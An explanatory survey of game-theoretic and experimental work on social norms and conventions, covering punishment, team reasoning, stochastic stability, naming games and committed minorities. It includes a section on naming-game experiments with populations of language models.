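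The fund still needs people to collect the money and impose the fines, and they might take bribes or do nothing. Lie-Panis and colleagues use the idea of leverage to explain how an institution can turn a weak motive to cooperate into a stronger incentive. If a person gives up 0.5 by supporting the fund and 2 by not free-riding, a concern for reputation worth 1 is enough to make them support the fund but not enough on its own to stop them free-riding. People therefore need some motive to cooperate before the institution can work.

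### Replies that explain only persistence

Another reply is that punishers lose little once punishment works. Suppose each member of the group holds back by mistake in 1% of rounds. A punisher loses an average of only 9 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.045 per round. If people also fail to punish 1% of the time, punishing those failures adds only about 0.004 to the loss. Joseph Henrich and Boyd argued in 2001 that the loss from enforcement shrinks at each level in this way, until a slight tendency to copy the majority can outweigh it.

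This makes a long chain of enforcement more plausible, because people may need only a very weak motive to maintain its higher levels. But the punisher's loss is small only because nearly everyone already complies. The same punisher would lose a hundred times as much per round if the other nine always held back, and someone who copied the majority would not punish at all. Axelrod's model also shows a danger in having few violations. When nobody defects, players do equally well with or without vengefulness, so the population may lose it and be unable to enforce the norm when it needs to.

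Competition between groups can add to this explanation, because groups that enforce useful rules may grow faster, or other groups may copy them. Without punishment, a contributor earns 2 less per round than a free rider in the same group, so competition between groups would have to be strong to protect contributors. Where punishment already works, a punisher earns only 0.045 less than someone who contributes but does not punish, so far weaker competition could be enough to protect punishers. Punishment also helps groups remain different from one another, because selfish newcomers pay fines and do not prosper.

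Since punishment can stabilise many rules, competition between groups could explain why useful rules become more common than rules like burning one's wealth. It does not explain how the first group came to enforce a useful rule. The explanation also assumes that a group's success depends on its members' welfare, but a group with a harmful rule could still survive if it were isolated or good at war.

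### Agreeing on what to punish

None of these replies removes the fourth premise. The modellers still specify which act counts as an offence, and the agents all recognise it. Three people who can coordinate to punish an offender can just as easily punish a generous person, and people can use a fund to fine those who refuse to waste their money.

People can come to agree while dealing with one another, so they need not agree completely at the start. When Fehr and Gächter allowed punishment, most subjects in fixed groups converged on contributing everything, while contributions in changing groups remained scattered. Members of the fixed groups could learn from their shared history what the others would accept. But most subjects already directed their punishment at people who gave too little. Being able to punish helped much less in places where people also punished those who gave a lot. Even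 people who agree that free riders deserve punishment may disagree about how much each person owes, especially if some have more to give than others.

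## What must already be known: payoffs, the best outcome and the rule

In the group of ten, anyone can work out that universal contribution is better than universal free-riding. Real groups are often less sure what would be best, and some critics object that equilibrium models of norms assume people already know. This objection combines three different assumptions:

- The players know the payoffs.
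- The modeller labels one outcome as best and explains the norm as a way of reaching it.
- The players agree on which acts count as following the rule.

### Which models assume what

Lewis's theory assumes that everyone's preferences are common knowledge. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, compare his conventions to Nash equilibria among people who know the payoff matrix. But people can be in a Nash equilibrium while knowing much less. For example, a driver who expects oncoming cars to keep left only needs to know that she herself would rather not hit one.

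Players need to know other people's payoffs if they have to predict behaviour they have never observed, or if they care what others lose. Bicchieri's utility function subtracts the loss that a violation causes someone else, so a player can't apply it without knowing roughly how large that loss is.

The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not mention a best outcome, so a theorist can show that hunting hare or burning one's wealth is stable without deciding whether it is good. But Ullmann-Margalit and Coleman must know which outcome is better, because they explain a norm by the improvement it brings. Groeber and colleagues must know which outcome is best, since they define norms and conventions by whether that outcome is an equilibrium.

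Calling an outcome "best" also requires a standard. Three of the four outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma allow no Pareto improvement, including the two in which one player exploits the other. Theorists can single out mutual cooperation by adding up the payoffs, which gives 6 for mutual cooperation and 5 for exploitation. But if a player who exploits a cooperator gets 7 instead of 5, the total is highest when one player exploits the other, even though each player still ranks the outcomes in the same order and defection is still the only equilibrium. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, exclude this case by definition, requiring mutual cooperation to have a higher total than exploitation.

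Most models of social norms assume some agreement about the rule. People who punish must recognise an offence, and observers who keep track of reputations must know what earns a bad one. According to *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms* (Sontuoso, 2024), game theorists usually assume that players have correct beliefs about what others will do and what others consider appropriate. Players can have correct beliefs without agreeing, because a person can know that their neighbours' standards differ from their own. Some newer models that Sontuoso reviews allow such differences. But to enforce a single rule, enough people must apply the same standard.

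The models discussed so far differ as follows:

| Model | Must players know the payoffs? | Does the modeller need a best outcome? | Must players agree on what counts as compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's conventions | Yes, everyone's | No | Yes |
| Puelma Touzel's evolving signals | No | No | No |
| Permanent retaliation | Their own | No | Yes |
| Bicchieri's transformed dilemma | Their own and others' losses | No | Yes |
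| Indirect reciprocity with shared standards | Their own | No | Yes |
| Norms explained as solutions to dilemmas | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, if sanctions enforce the norm |

The objection that theorists assume a known optimum therefore applies to explanations of norms as solutions to dilemmas, but not to equilibrium analysis in general. Grose and Paternotte argue that theorists concentrate on games where a better outcome exists but is not an equilibrium, because they find those games interesting. The theory also allows norms to arise in other games.

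### When knowing the best outcome is not enough

Suppose the players do know the payoffs and agree on the best outcome. In the Hi-Lo game, which Thomas Schelling introduced and the economist Michael Bacharach named, this still does not tell an ideally rational player what to do:

| | Other chooses Hi | Other chooses Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Hi | **2**, **2** | 0, 0 |
| Choose Lo | 0, 0 | **1**, **1** |

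Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and both players prefer the one where they both choose Hi. Unlike in the stag hunt, neither option is safe. Choosing Hi is better if the other player is more than one-third likely to choose it, and Gold and Colman report that almost everyone chooses Hi in experiments.

Yet if a player reasons only about best replies, the reasoning is circular, as it is for Gilbert's Sally, who should press red only if Joe will. Both players do better if they both choose Hi, but this does not remove the circularity, because Lo is still the best reply to Lo.

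Gold and Colman reject several attempts to escape this circle:

- A player with no idea what the other will do might treat both choices as equally likely. Hi then yields 1 on average and Lo yields ½. But the other player can reproduce this reasoning and will then choose Hi for certain, which contradicts the assumption that both choices were equally likely.
- John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed an additional principle of rationality in 1988, according to which players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone. This gives the right answer but does not explain it, and Harsanyi later abandoned the principle.
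- Players might care about each other. However, both get the same payoff in every outcome, so any weighted average of the two payoffs leaves the table unchanged.

Harsanyi changed his mind because of an argument by Aumann about a version of the stag hunt. In that version, a hunter who goes after hare gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if the other also hunts hare. Both hunters therefore want the other to hunt stag, whatever they plan to do themselves, so a promise to hunt stag reveals nothing about their own plans. The argument does not apply to Hi-Lo, where a player who planned to choose Lo would want the other to choose Lo too. One player could solve the problem by saying "Hi", but people choose Hi even when they can't talk.

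### Reasoning as a team

Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold argue that people can solve Hi-Lo by team reasoning. Each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other player will do?" They look for the combination of actions that is best for the group, which in Hi-Lo is for both to choose Hi, and then do their own part in it.

Team reasoning requires three assumptions. The players must identify with the group, that is, think of it as a single agent with a single objective. They must be confident enough that the others reason in the same way, and in the simplest version it is common knowledge that everyone does. The group must also rank one outcome above all the others.

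The last assumption limits what team reasoning can explain. Team reasoning cannot determine which side of the road drivers should use, because both are equally good. Nor can it determine where Adam and Berta should spend the evening if the team's objective is their total payoff, which is 3 at either place. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, players who reason as a team should cooperate, since 6 is the highest total. But when the exploiter gets 7, two outcomes tie for the highest total, and team reasoning does not determine which player should exploit the other. It therefore explains how people reach an optimum they have already identified, but cannot replace conventions for choosing between equally good alternatives.

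Bacharach also considered people who are unsure whether others identify with the group. Suppose that each of Skyrms's two hunters does so with probability w, and that a hunter who does not will hunt hare. If those who identify hunt stag, the expected total is

8w² + 6w(1 − w) + 6(1 − w)².

This is more than the 6 they would get by always hunting hare only if w is above three quarters, the same confidence that an individual hunter needed. But in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector raises the total from 2 to 5. People who care only about the total should therefore cooperate even with someone they expect to exploit them, which Bicchieri's conditional cooperators would not do.

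Gold and Colman argue that changing players' preferences cannot do what team reasoning does. *Cooperation, Fairness and Team Reasoning* calls a claim of this kind the incompatibility claim. Gold and Colman's argument works for players who care about each other's payoffs, but not for every preference. Suppose people get extra satisfaction, worth a, from doing their part in the best outcome, whatever the other player does. Choosing Hi then yields 2 + a if the other player chooses Hi and a if the other chooses Lo, while choosing Lo yields 0 or 1 respectively. If a is greater than 1, Hi is strictly dominant. This preference already includes the idea of having a part to play, so it may only restate team reasoning. But because it can also lead people to choose Hi, the experiments do not establish how people reason.

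Team reasoning also doesn't explain why people should identify with a group. Bacharach treats identification as a psychological matter that depends on how someone frames the situation. Gold and Colman think that someone who identifies with the group is rational to choose Hi, but they doubt that rationality alone can require anyone to identify with it. They suggest looking to morality for a reason.

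### Equality against reciprocity

Payoffs don't usually rank the outcomes as clearly as they do in Hi-Lo. People can know every payoff and still disagree about what they owe each other. A trust experiment by Bicchieri and Erte Xiao created this kind of conflict between reciprocity and equality.

In the experiment in *When Equality Trumps Reciprocity* (Xiao and Bicchieri 2008, an earlier version of their 2010 article), the investor could send 10 experimental dollars or nothing. If the investor sent 10, the trustee received 30 and could return any multiple of 5. In one treatment, both players started with 40, so after the transfer the investor had 30 and the trustee had 70. Returning 20 would leave them with 50 each. In the other treatment, the investor started with 80, so the transfer left both players with 70 and returning anything would make them unequal.

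| Among trustees who received money | Equal start (22 trustees) | Richer investor (23 trustees) |
|---|---|---|
| Returned nothing | 32% | 61% |
| Returned at least 10 | 55% | 26% |
| Average return, if above zero | 16.0 | 9.4 |

Once the investor has sent the money, the total is fixed at 100 in the first treatment and 140 in the second. Returning money only moves it from one person to the other, so every possible choice is Pareto efficient. Trustees therefore cannot decide how much to return by identifying the efficient outcomes.

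Xiao and Bicchieri suggest that trustees with richer investors may have used equality as an excuse for keeping the money, but the results can't distinguish this from a sincere preference for equality. In the equal-start treatment, 41% of trustees returned exactly 20, the amount that made both players equal. They could have reciprocated by returning only 10, which would have covered what the investor sent, so at least some of them seem to have cared about equality even when it cost them more money.

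The trustees' expectations also conflicted when the investor was richer. About 60% thought the investor expected to get nothing back, but only about a third thought the investor believed trustees should return nothing. Many therefore thought the investor expected a choice that he or she would not approve of. Even correct beliefs about what people would do would not have settled what the trustees ought to do.

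### What each member owes

A group can also agree on the best total and disagree about how to divide the burden. Reuben and Riedl (2013), in *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations*, studied groups of three in which each point contributed usually returned half a point to every member. They compared groups of equals with three kinds of unequal group:

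- One member had 40 points and the others 20, but nobody could contribute more than 20.
- One member had 40 points and could contribute all of them.
- Everyone had 20 points, but one member received three quarters of a point for each point contributed.

In every group, the total payoff was highest if everyone contributed the maximum, but this left the members equally well off in only some groups. In the first kind of unequal group, the richer member would then end up with 50 and the others with 30. In the second kind, each member would end up with 40.

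The researchers asked 225 students who did not take part what would be fair. Full contributions were the most common answer for every kind of group, but support fell from 59% for groups of equals to 31% where one member benefited more. They then asked what two members should contribute if the third gave less than the maximum:

| Share of answers matching each rule | Equal contributions | In proportion to endowment | In proportion to benefit | Equal earnings |
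|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members equal | 74% | – | – | – |
| One richer, same maximum | 32% | 24% | – | 14% |
| One richer, higher maximum | 12% | 36% | – | 26% |
| One benefits more | 16% | – | 24% | 29% |

A dash means that the rule coincides with equal contributions. Nobody proposed a rule that most people accepted for any of the unequal groups.

A separate set of 210 subjects played the game for ten periods. Without punishment, contributions declined in every kind of group, and differences between members did not matter much. With punishment, everyone contributed the maximum in at least half the periods in about 40% of groups. The remaining groups developed different patterns. Where one member was richer but had the same maximum contribution, that member contributed about as much as the others, 13.1 points compared with 13.8. Where the richer member could contribute more, that member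 averaged 22.3 points and the others 13.8.

Reuben and Riedl also used data on whom the subjects punished to estimate which rule they were enforcing. In both kinds of group with a richer member, rich and poor members enforced roughly the same rule. When everyone had the same maximum contribution, they punished departures from equal contributions. When the richer member could contribute more, they punished as though that member owed about twice as much as the others.

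Members who received different benefits agreed less. Those who benefited more punished others for giving less than they themselves gave. Those who benefited less punished as though the other member owed twice their own contribution, which would have equalised earnings. Each side favoured the rule that cost it less. This evidence is weaker, because the disagreement largely disappeared when the researchers included the groups that had achieved full contributions. The researchers also combined data from many groups, so some groups may have agreed internally on different rules.

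The experiment supports part of the complaint about prior agreement. Knowing how to maximise the total did not determine what most groups enforced, and agreement was harder when several rules seemed fair. But people did not need to start with a consensus. In the groups with a richer member, subjects enforced the rule that was most popular in the survey, although only about a third of respondents had chosen it. A modest lead may be enough to make one rule stand out, and punishment can then get people who preferred other rules to follow it.

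### The same payoffs under another description

When Reuben and Riedl changed how much a richer member could contribute, the rule that people followed changed too. A modeller can include that limit in the game. Other influences on the rule leave the payoffs unchanged. A neighbour who helps someone move house might expect a favour in return, while a hired worker would expect money, even if both gave up the same time and produced the same benefit. The Orma players who recognised harambee in a laboratory game brought a rule to it that was not part of its payoffs.

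Grose and Paternotte use "context" for everything that the parameters of a game leave out. They point out that Binmore represents its influence through habits from a familiar game, while Bicchieri represents it through changed payoffs. The two approaches are not equivalent, because it may be impossible to turn the unfamiliar game into the familiar one by adjusting its payoffs.

In Bicchieri's account, expectations both help people choose a best reply and determine whether they care about the norm at all. This causes difficulty when a game has more than one round. In a standard model of uncertainty, a player assigns probabilities to the other player's possible types, such as norm follower or defector, and revises them after each round. But if my partner's defection makes me stop caring about the norm, I have changed type, and my partner's original estimate no longer describes me. This adds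 to Grose and Paternotte's objection that the account can fit almost any behaviour.

The objection is much weaker if researchers measure the context before they try to explain behaviour. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber did this in 2013, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. They described variants of the dictator game to one group of subjects and asked them to rate how socially appropriate each action was, paying them for matching the most common rating. They then used these ratings to predict what other subjects would do in each variant. This method can show that a new description changes the norm, but researchers still have to collect new ratings for each new description.

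### Preferences that depend on other people's

Another approach is to model how a group shapes what its members want. *Modeling norm-governed communities with conditional games* (Ross, Stirling and Tummolini, 2024) uses an extension of game theory in which people's preferences can depend on those of others. Preferences in a standard game are fixed, though players may have to guess what they are, whereas players in a conditional game can start with unsettled preferences and influence one another until their preferences align.

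A much simplified example shows the idea. Suppose an experienced employee is 80% likely to care about a norm of cooperation. A newcomer comes to care about it with probability 0.9 if the experienced employee does, and 0.1 otherwise. The newcomer will then care with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

In the earlier calculation, with a sensitivity of k = 1, people should cooperate with anyone more than 50% likely to follow the norm. A colleague who knew only these figures should therefore cooperate with the newcomer. In this example, social influence determines which game people are playing, and ordinary equilibrium analysis then predicts what they do.

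Ross and colleagues contrast their approach, conditional games, with a model that Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov published in 2016 for laboratory games. That model covers only norms that increase total welfare as more people follow them. It therefore excludes cases described by the economist Timur Kuran, in which people publicly support a rule they privately dislike and everyone would be better off without it. Conditional games are meant to cover norms that shape preferences as well as reflect them.

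Ross and colleagues have so far simulated a collective-good game as a proof of concept, not a tested theory of how norms change. A modeller still has to specify who influences whom and how strongly. Specifying this makes part of the context explicit, but it does not predict whether people will see a new situation as a favour, a job or a village collection.

If norms do shape preferences, they also complicate the idea of a best outcome. Suppose people obey a rule only because they fear disapproval, and all of them would prefer to abolish it. Abolition would then be a Pareto improvement. But if some of them later come to value the rule, abolishing it would make them worse off, even if it made nobody poorer. A theorist who judged the rule by their new preferences would be using a standard that the rule had helped to create.

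## How conventions arise by trial, imitation and error

People rarely work out a convention before they follow one. They see what others have done, respond as seems best and sometimes make mistakes. *Convention for One Thought* notes that much of the work on conventions since Lewis concerns how groups arrive at them through learning and cultural evolution. Binmore relied on this kind of adaptation to explain coordination without common knowledge. Economists began to model this process in detail in the early 1990s, and their models also predict which of several equilibria a population will reach.

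### Sampling the past

Peyton Young published one such model in 1993. People meet at random to play a coordination game, and as Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, explains, each of them chooses in three steps:

1. They look at a random sample of what others did in the last m periods.
2. They choose the best reply to that sample, as if people would go on acting in the same proportions.
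3. With a small probability ε, they ignore the sample and choose at random.

These players need to know their own payoffs but nobody else's. They don't consider what others expect or try to influence what others will do later.

Suppose each of Skyrms's hunters looks at 20 past choices. With the payoffs used earlier (4 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting it alone and 3 for hare), stag is the better reply if more than 15 of those choices were stag, and the two are equally good at exactly 15. A village that has always hunted hare can change only after at least 15 mistaken stag hunts, close enough together for one hunter to see them all. In a village that has always hunted stag, five mistaken hare hunts are enough to make hare as good a reply as stag for a hunter who sees them all. Leaving hare therefore takes three times as many mistakes as leaving stag.

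### Risk dominance and stochastic stability

In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) studied a related process in which more successful strategies spread through a finite population while some people randomly change strategy, or mutate. They found that these mutations drastically reduce the number of equilibria that matter in the long run. *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm 1998) gives a simple version in which each person independently abandons the current convention with probability ε in every round, and then everyone switches to the best reply to the resulting mix of strategies.

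With ten hunters, at least eight must try stag at once to end a hare convention, but only three must try hare to end a stag convention. If P(hare → stag) and P(stag → hare) are the probabilities of these events, the long-run share of rounds that the group spends hunting stag is

P(hare → stag) / [P(hare → stag) + P(stag → hare)].

When ε is 0.1, the two probabilities are about 0.0000004 and 0.07. A stag convention lasts 14 rounds on average and a hare convention about 2.7 million, so the group hunts stag in roughly five rounds out of every million. When ε is 0.01, it hunts stag in about four rounds out of every 100 billion.

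A convention is stochastically stable if the share of time people follow it in the long run does not shrink to zero as mistakes become ever rarer. In this example, only hunting hare is stochastically stable.

In games with two strategies, this result depends on a property that Harsanyi and Selten defined in 1988. A strategy is risk dominant if a player would prefer it when the other player is equally likely to choose either. Suppose that the first strategy yields a against itself and b against the second, while the second yields c against the first and d against itself. The first is the better reply when the share of people using it is above

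x* = (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)],

and it is risk dominant if x* is below one half. For stag, x* is 3/4, so hare is risk dominant. This is the choice of Skyrms's cautious player, but the hunters in these models need not be cautious. Hare prevails because accidents seldom dislodge it.

In the Hi-Lo game, x* for Hi is 1/3, so the same process favours the better equilibrium without the players having to reason as a team. In the driving game, x* is 1/2, and the population spends half its time on each side of the road. Players can therefore select an equilibrium without knowing which outcome is best, but it need not be the best one. In the stag hunt, for example, the hunters would favour stag only if hare were worth less than 2.

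### Which mistakes people make

So far, every mistake has been equally likely. Young also describes a version in which mistakes are rarer the more they lower a player's payoff. A player chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected payoff and β measures how precisely the player responds to payoffs. With β = 1, a hunter surrounded by hare hunters tries stag about 5% of the time, since doing so lowers the expected payoff by 3. A hunter surrounded by stag hunters tries hare 27% of the time, since doing so lowers it by only 1. This difference favours hare even more than equally likely mistakes do.

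But people might experiment more when they are dissatisfied. If the ten hunters try stag 30% of the time under the hare convention, and try hare only 1% of the time under the stag convention, they will hunt stag in about 93% of rounds. Predicting the outcome from the payoffs alone therefore requires an assumption about how often people experiment under each convention.

Populations can do better when their members respond to payoffs somewhat imprecisely. Mengesha, Sun and Roy (2026), in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms*, simulated populations whose members could change both their strategies and which game they believed they were playing. Cooperation and average welfare were highest at moderate precision. High precision combined with strong risk aversion kept populations in equilibria with low payoffs.

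### How long selection takes

A long-run prediction is useful only if it comes true soon enough to matter. Sandholm considers 200 people who all choose Lo in the Hi-Lo game and make mistakes 10% of the time. The theory predicts that they will eventually switch to Hi, but the switch requires more than a third of them to try Hi in the same round. Even if each round lasted one second, the expected wait would be about 200 billion years. Sandholm and Ady Pauzner also showed that a population that keeps growing, even very slowly, will almost certainly never switch if mistakes are rare enough.

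In large populations where anyone can meet anyone, the convention that arises first is thus a better prediction than the risk-dominant one. This fits Young's observation that otherwise similar communities can follow different conventions when they have little contact. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* gives the example of wedding rings, which nearly everyone wears on the left hand in some European countries and on the right in others.

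Conventions change much faster than Sandholm's calculation suggests. At the start of the nineteenth century, Spanish writers spelled the word for "only" as "solo". By the end of the century, "sólo" had quickly become dominant, and it remained so until the 2010s, when writers swiftly returned to "solo", perhaps because it is easier to type on American keyboards. A model in which a large part of the population has to err independently at the same moment must therefore be missing something.

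### Neighbours, flexibility and talk

One missing element is that people deal mostly with those around them. Glenn Ellison studied people arranged in a circle who interact only with their two immediate neighbours. Suppose that twelve hunters in a circle all hunt stag until two adjacent hunters try hare by mistake. The hunter on each side of this pair now has one neighbour hunting stag and one hunting hare. Hare is the better reply to an even split, so these two hunters switch, and the next hunter on each side switches a round later. If nobody makes another mistake, all twelve are hunting hare after five rounds.

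If two adjacent hunters switch to hare by mistake, hare can spread around the whole circle, however large it is. Returning to stag is much harder, because hare will spread again from any two adjacent hunters who keep hunting it. Local interaction makes it credible that the predicted convention will arise within a human timescale, but in the stag hunt this means that people reach the worse convention sooner.

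This result can reverse when people are able to be flexible. In a model that Sandholm adapts from Goyal and Janssen, a person can give up some payoff to keep both options open, as someone does by learning two languages. A hunter with one neighbour of each kind could then join both and average 3.5 minus the amount given up, which is better than 3 if that amount is below one half. Once both neighbours are hunting stag or able to do so, the hunter can hunt stag all the time and avoid this loss, so stag spreads instead of hare.

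Talk can have a similar effect even if the words have no meaning at first. If all hare hunters use the same greeting, a hunter loses nothing by adopting an unused one and hunting stag only with people who return it. Once a second hunter does the same, the two get 4 when they meet, and others have a reason to copy them. But Sandholm notes that the expected wait for such a change again grows exponentially with population size.

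Real networks also contain links between distant people. In *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies*, Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues (2026) simulated the spread of a new norm that gave people who coordinated on it an advantage over the old one. They varied the size of this advantage and how often people simply copied their neighbours. Long-distance links could speed up the new norm's spread, but they could also help the old norm compete with it. Where people were highly conformist, the new norm could fail despite its advantage if its first adopters had too few links with one another.

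### Agents that know only their own rewards

Young's players observe what other people did, but the software agents in Shoham and Tennenholtz's *On the emergence of social conventions* (1997) remember only their own actions and the rewards that followed. The agents meet in random pairs, and an agent changes its action when the other action has earned it a larger total over the period it remembers.

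In Shoham and Tennenholtz's coordination game, two agents get 1 each if they match and lose 1 each if they don't. They proved that such a population eventually settles on one action and never leaves it. When there are only two actions, an agent can tell from its reward what its partner did, so the rule amounts to choosing the action the agent has met most often.

They then ran simulations with 100 agents, usually 4,000 for each setting, and counted how often most of the agents agreed within a fixed number of meetings:

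- Forgetting often helped. With complete memories, more than 85% of the agents agreed within 800 meetings in 3,010 of the 4,000 simulations. When agents erased their memories each time they changed action, this rose to 3,298, because old experiences came from a time when the others were behaving differently.
- Agents that reconsidered their choices less often took longer to agree.
- Additional options slowed agreement only moderately. The number of options had to rise more than fourfold to halve the number of successes.

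Their proof also covers a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and loses 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator loses 3. Agents that lose by defecting against each other eventually try cooperating, though in practice this took so long that the rule was useless for most purposes. Universal cooperation lasts only because the agents never experiment, since an agent that defected once would get 3 instead of 1.

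The rule also depends on whether rewards are positive or negative. If a mismatch in the coordination game yielded 0 instead of −1, an agent's total for its current action could never fall below zero, the total for an untried action, so no agent would ever switch. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge that some readers will find this dependence jarring, since adding the same amount to every payoff does not change a game's equilibria.

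### Bargaining with small samples

Edoardo Gallo's 2014 experiment, which Young describes, tested how much people's samples matter. Six buyers each bargained repeatedly with a computerised seller over 17 units. The buyer and the seller each demanded a share, and both got nothing if their demands added up to more than 17. Before each demand, each buyer saw some of the seller's recent demands to that buyer's neighbours in a network.

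In 11 of the 13 groups in Gallo's experiment, at least five buyers came to demand the same amount for four rounds in a row. This took 33 rounds on average, and the amount ranged from 9 to 14 across groups. Young's theory predicts that people with small samples will settle for less, because a few high demands from the other side are enough to lower their expectations. As predicted, buyers who each saw eight past demands asked for about 10% more than buyers in a network where five of the six saw only two. But Gallo programmed the seller to follow Young's process with 5% errors, so the experiment shows only how people respond to such a seller.

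### Naming a face

The closest experimental test of how conventions begin uses a naming game. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the minimal version, in which agents start with no words for an object. A speaker picks a word they know, or invents one, and says it to a randomly chosen hearer. If the hearer knows the word, both forget all their other words for the object. If not, the hearer adds it to their list. The population comes to agree on one word, even though no agent sees which word is most common.

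Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, ran a similar game online with groups of 24, 48 and 96 people. In each round, the two players in each pair saw a photograph of a face and simultaneously typed a name for it. Each player gained $0.50 if the names matched and lost $0.25 if they didn't. They then saw what their partner had typed. Players were not told the size of the group, and they had no incentive to make the whole group agree.

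The result depended on who could meet whom:

- Where anyone could meet anyone, every group agreed on a single name. Groups of 24 did so by round 22, and the group of 96 took about as long.
- Where each person had only four possible partners, no group agreed. The most popular name reached a third of the players on average, and people matched less than 75% of the time even after 25 rounds.

Players with few partners matched sooner at first, sometimes half the time by round 4, because they kept meeting the same people. But this also produced small areas with different names, and players on the borders had no reason to adopt one name rather than another. Local interaction helps a convention spread in Ellison's circle because one option is risk dominant, an advantage that none of the names had.

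In every group, players suggested more names than there were people, and the results were the same when they had to choose from a randomly ordered list of ten, so the players probably didn't agree just because familiar names stood out. This is good evidence that a population can create a convention without leaders, an announcement or a reward for general agreement.

### Committed minorities

A few people who refuse to follow a group's convention may be able to change it. Damon Centola and colleagues tested this in 2018 in ten groups of 20 to 30 people who had already agreed on a name. They added confederates who always used a different one. According to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the share of confederates needed to overturn the convention was between 21% and 25%.

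A committed quarter of a group can be enough to change a convention because people respond to small samples, even though drivers do best to change sides only once more than half of the others have. Suppose that in each round every ordinary member of a large group looks at the latest choices of three random people and copies the majority. If 25% of the group are committed to a new name, about 16% of the ordinary members will see it at least twice and adopt it. The new name's total share then rises to 37%, and in the next two rounds to 48% and 60%. With 10% committed, its share stalls at about 17%.

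In this calculation, if people look at three choices, the committed minority must be larger than 11% of the group to overturn the convention. If they look at eleven, it must be larger than about 24%, which is close to the experimental result. Larger samples make a convention harder to overturn, just as they made Gallo's buyers harder to push down.

A determined minority can change a convention without many accidents happening at once, but its members have to accept failures until others join them. Young observes that religious leaders and village elders are well placed to set such an example, but they have much to lose if it fails and may be among the least willing to try.

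### Populations of language models

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play the naming game in place of humans. Each population consisted of 24 to 200 copies of a model, and each copy had a memory of its recent rounds. The populations reached shared conventions, and committed minorities could overturn them.

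Some names won more often than others even when individual models showed no initial preference between them. This can happen if a model is quicker to abandon one name than another after a mismatch. As with the dissatisfied hunters, this difference can decide which convention wins even though the payoffs are equal.

Critics argued that the results could reflect what the models had read in training. They also called it trivial that a model keeps using a word after a successful match, since the game's rules had removed its other words. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this rule is standard in naming games. It adds that the experiment was meant to study how populations of models behave in an established setting, not whether conventions emerge under arbitrary conditions. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it also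 means that the results provide little evidence about how conventions arise without such rules.

Later work has found large differences between language models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* covers twelve models, and those that reached a convention did so 2 to 28 times faster than the classical naming game predicts. The researchers could estimate a tipping point for seven models, and none of these estimates fell in the human range. Two models switched conventions when 20% of the population was committed to the alternative, and five needed 30% or more. In two others, no minority the researchers tested overturned the convention. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) also reports that the outcome depends on the model's architecture. These populations are therefore poor substitutes for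 human subjects, but they show that agents that behave quite differently can arrive at conventions.

### What the designers supply

All these populations start without a convention, but they do start with a set of options or some relevant knowledge. The designers usually choose the options. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), for example, the agents can use only two words. Centola and Baronchelli's players could type whatever they liked, but they already knew what a name was and that the task called for one.

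The designers also reward players for matching, which makes the situation a coordination game from the start. Players do not have to discover that agreement is worthwhile, and they cannot gain by leaving others to bear the burden of a rule. They also do not need to think that anyone ought to use the common name. The experiments are therefore evidence about how conventions arise, and only indirectly about social norms.

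Finally, the players get clear feedback on the same problem again and again. They therefore don't have to work out which past situations are relevant to the present one, a question that Cubitt and Sugden thought people need shared standards to answer. Young's hunters treat every earlier hunt as an example of the hunt they now face. Centola and Baronchelli's players saw the same face in every round. If each round had shown a different face, they would also have had to agree on whether a name that worked for one face should carry over to the next.

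## How norms arise, and where the sense of obligation comes from

People who have settled on a name for a face expect each other to use it, but they need not think that anyone ought to. *Normativity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, distinguishes expectations about what people should do from statistical expectations about what they will do. A person may well feel wronged when a neighbour doesn't return a favour as expected, but not when expected rain doesn't come. An explanation of how a norm arises therefore has to cover both why people came to behave alike and why they came to think they should, though most formal models deal only with the behaviour.

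### Trust between strangers

*Trust Among Strangers* (Bicchieri, Duffy and Tolle, 2004) simulates a population that plays a trust game. A sender can keep a sum of money or give it to a receiver, in which case it triples. The receiver can then keep all of the tripled sum or return half. Each player is equally likely to be sender or receiver, so each needs a plan for both roles.

Suppose the sender starts with 2. Two people who always trust and always reciprocate average 3 each per round, and two people who do neither average 1 each. When someone of the first kind meets someone of the second, the first averages 0 and the second averages 4. These payoffs are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, so trust cannot last among people who meet only once.

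In the simulations, strategies that earned more became more common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players had four unconditional strategies and 16 that depended on earlier play, and games lasted between 1 and 30 rounds. As the games grew longer, trusting and reciprocating became widespread. The stable populations consisted mostly of players using conditional strategies, which differed in how often and how harshly they punished betrayal, along with a few unconditional cooperators. Because everyone behaved the same way, an observer might have concluded that they were all following the same unconditional rule.

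Bicchieri and colleagues derive this behaviour from repetition and a given set of conditional strategies, and they say they are not modelling how expectations of trustworthiness emerge. A sender who stops trusting after a betrayal follows the same strategy whether they feel wronged or only want to avoid losing more money.

### Neighbours who copy success

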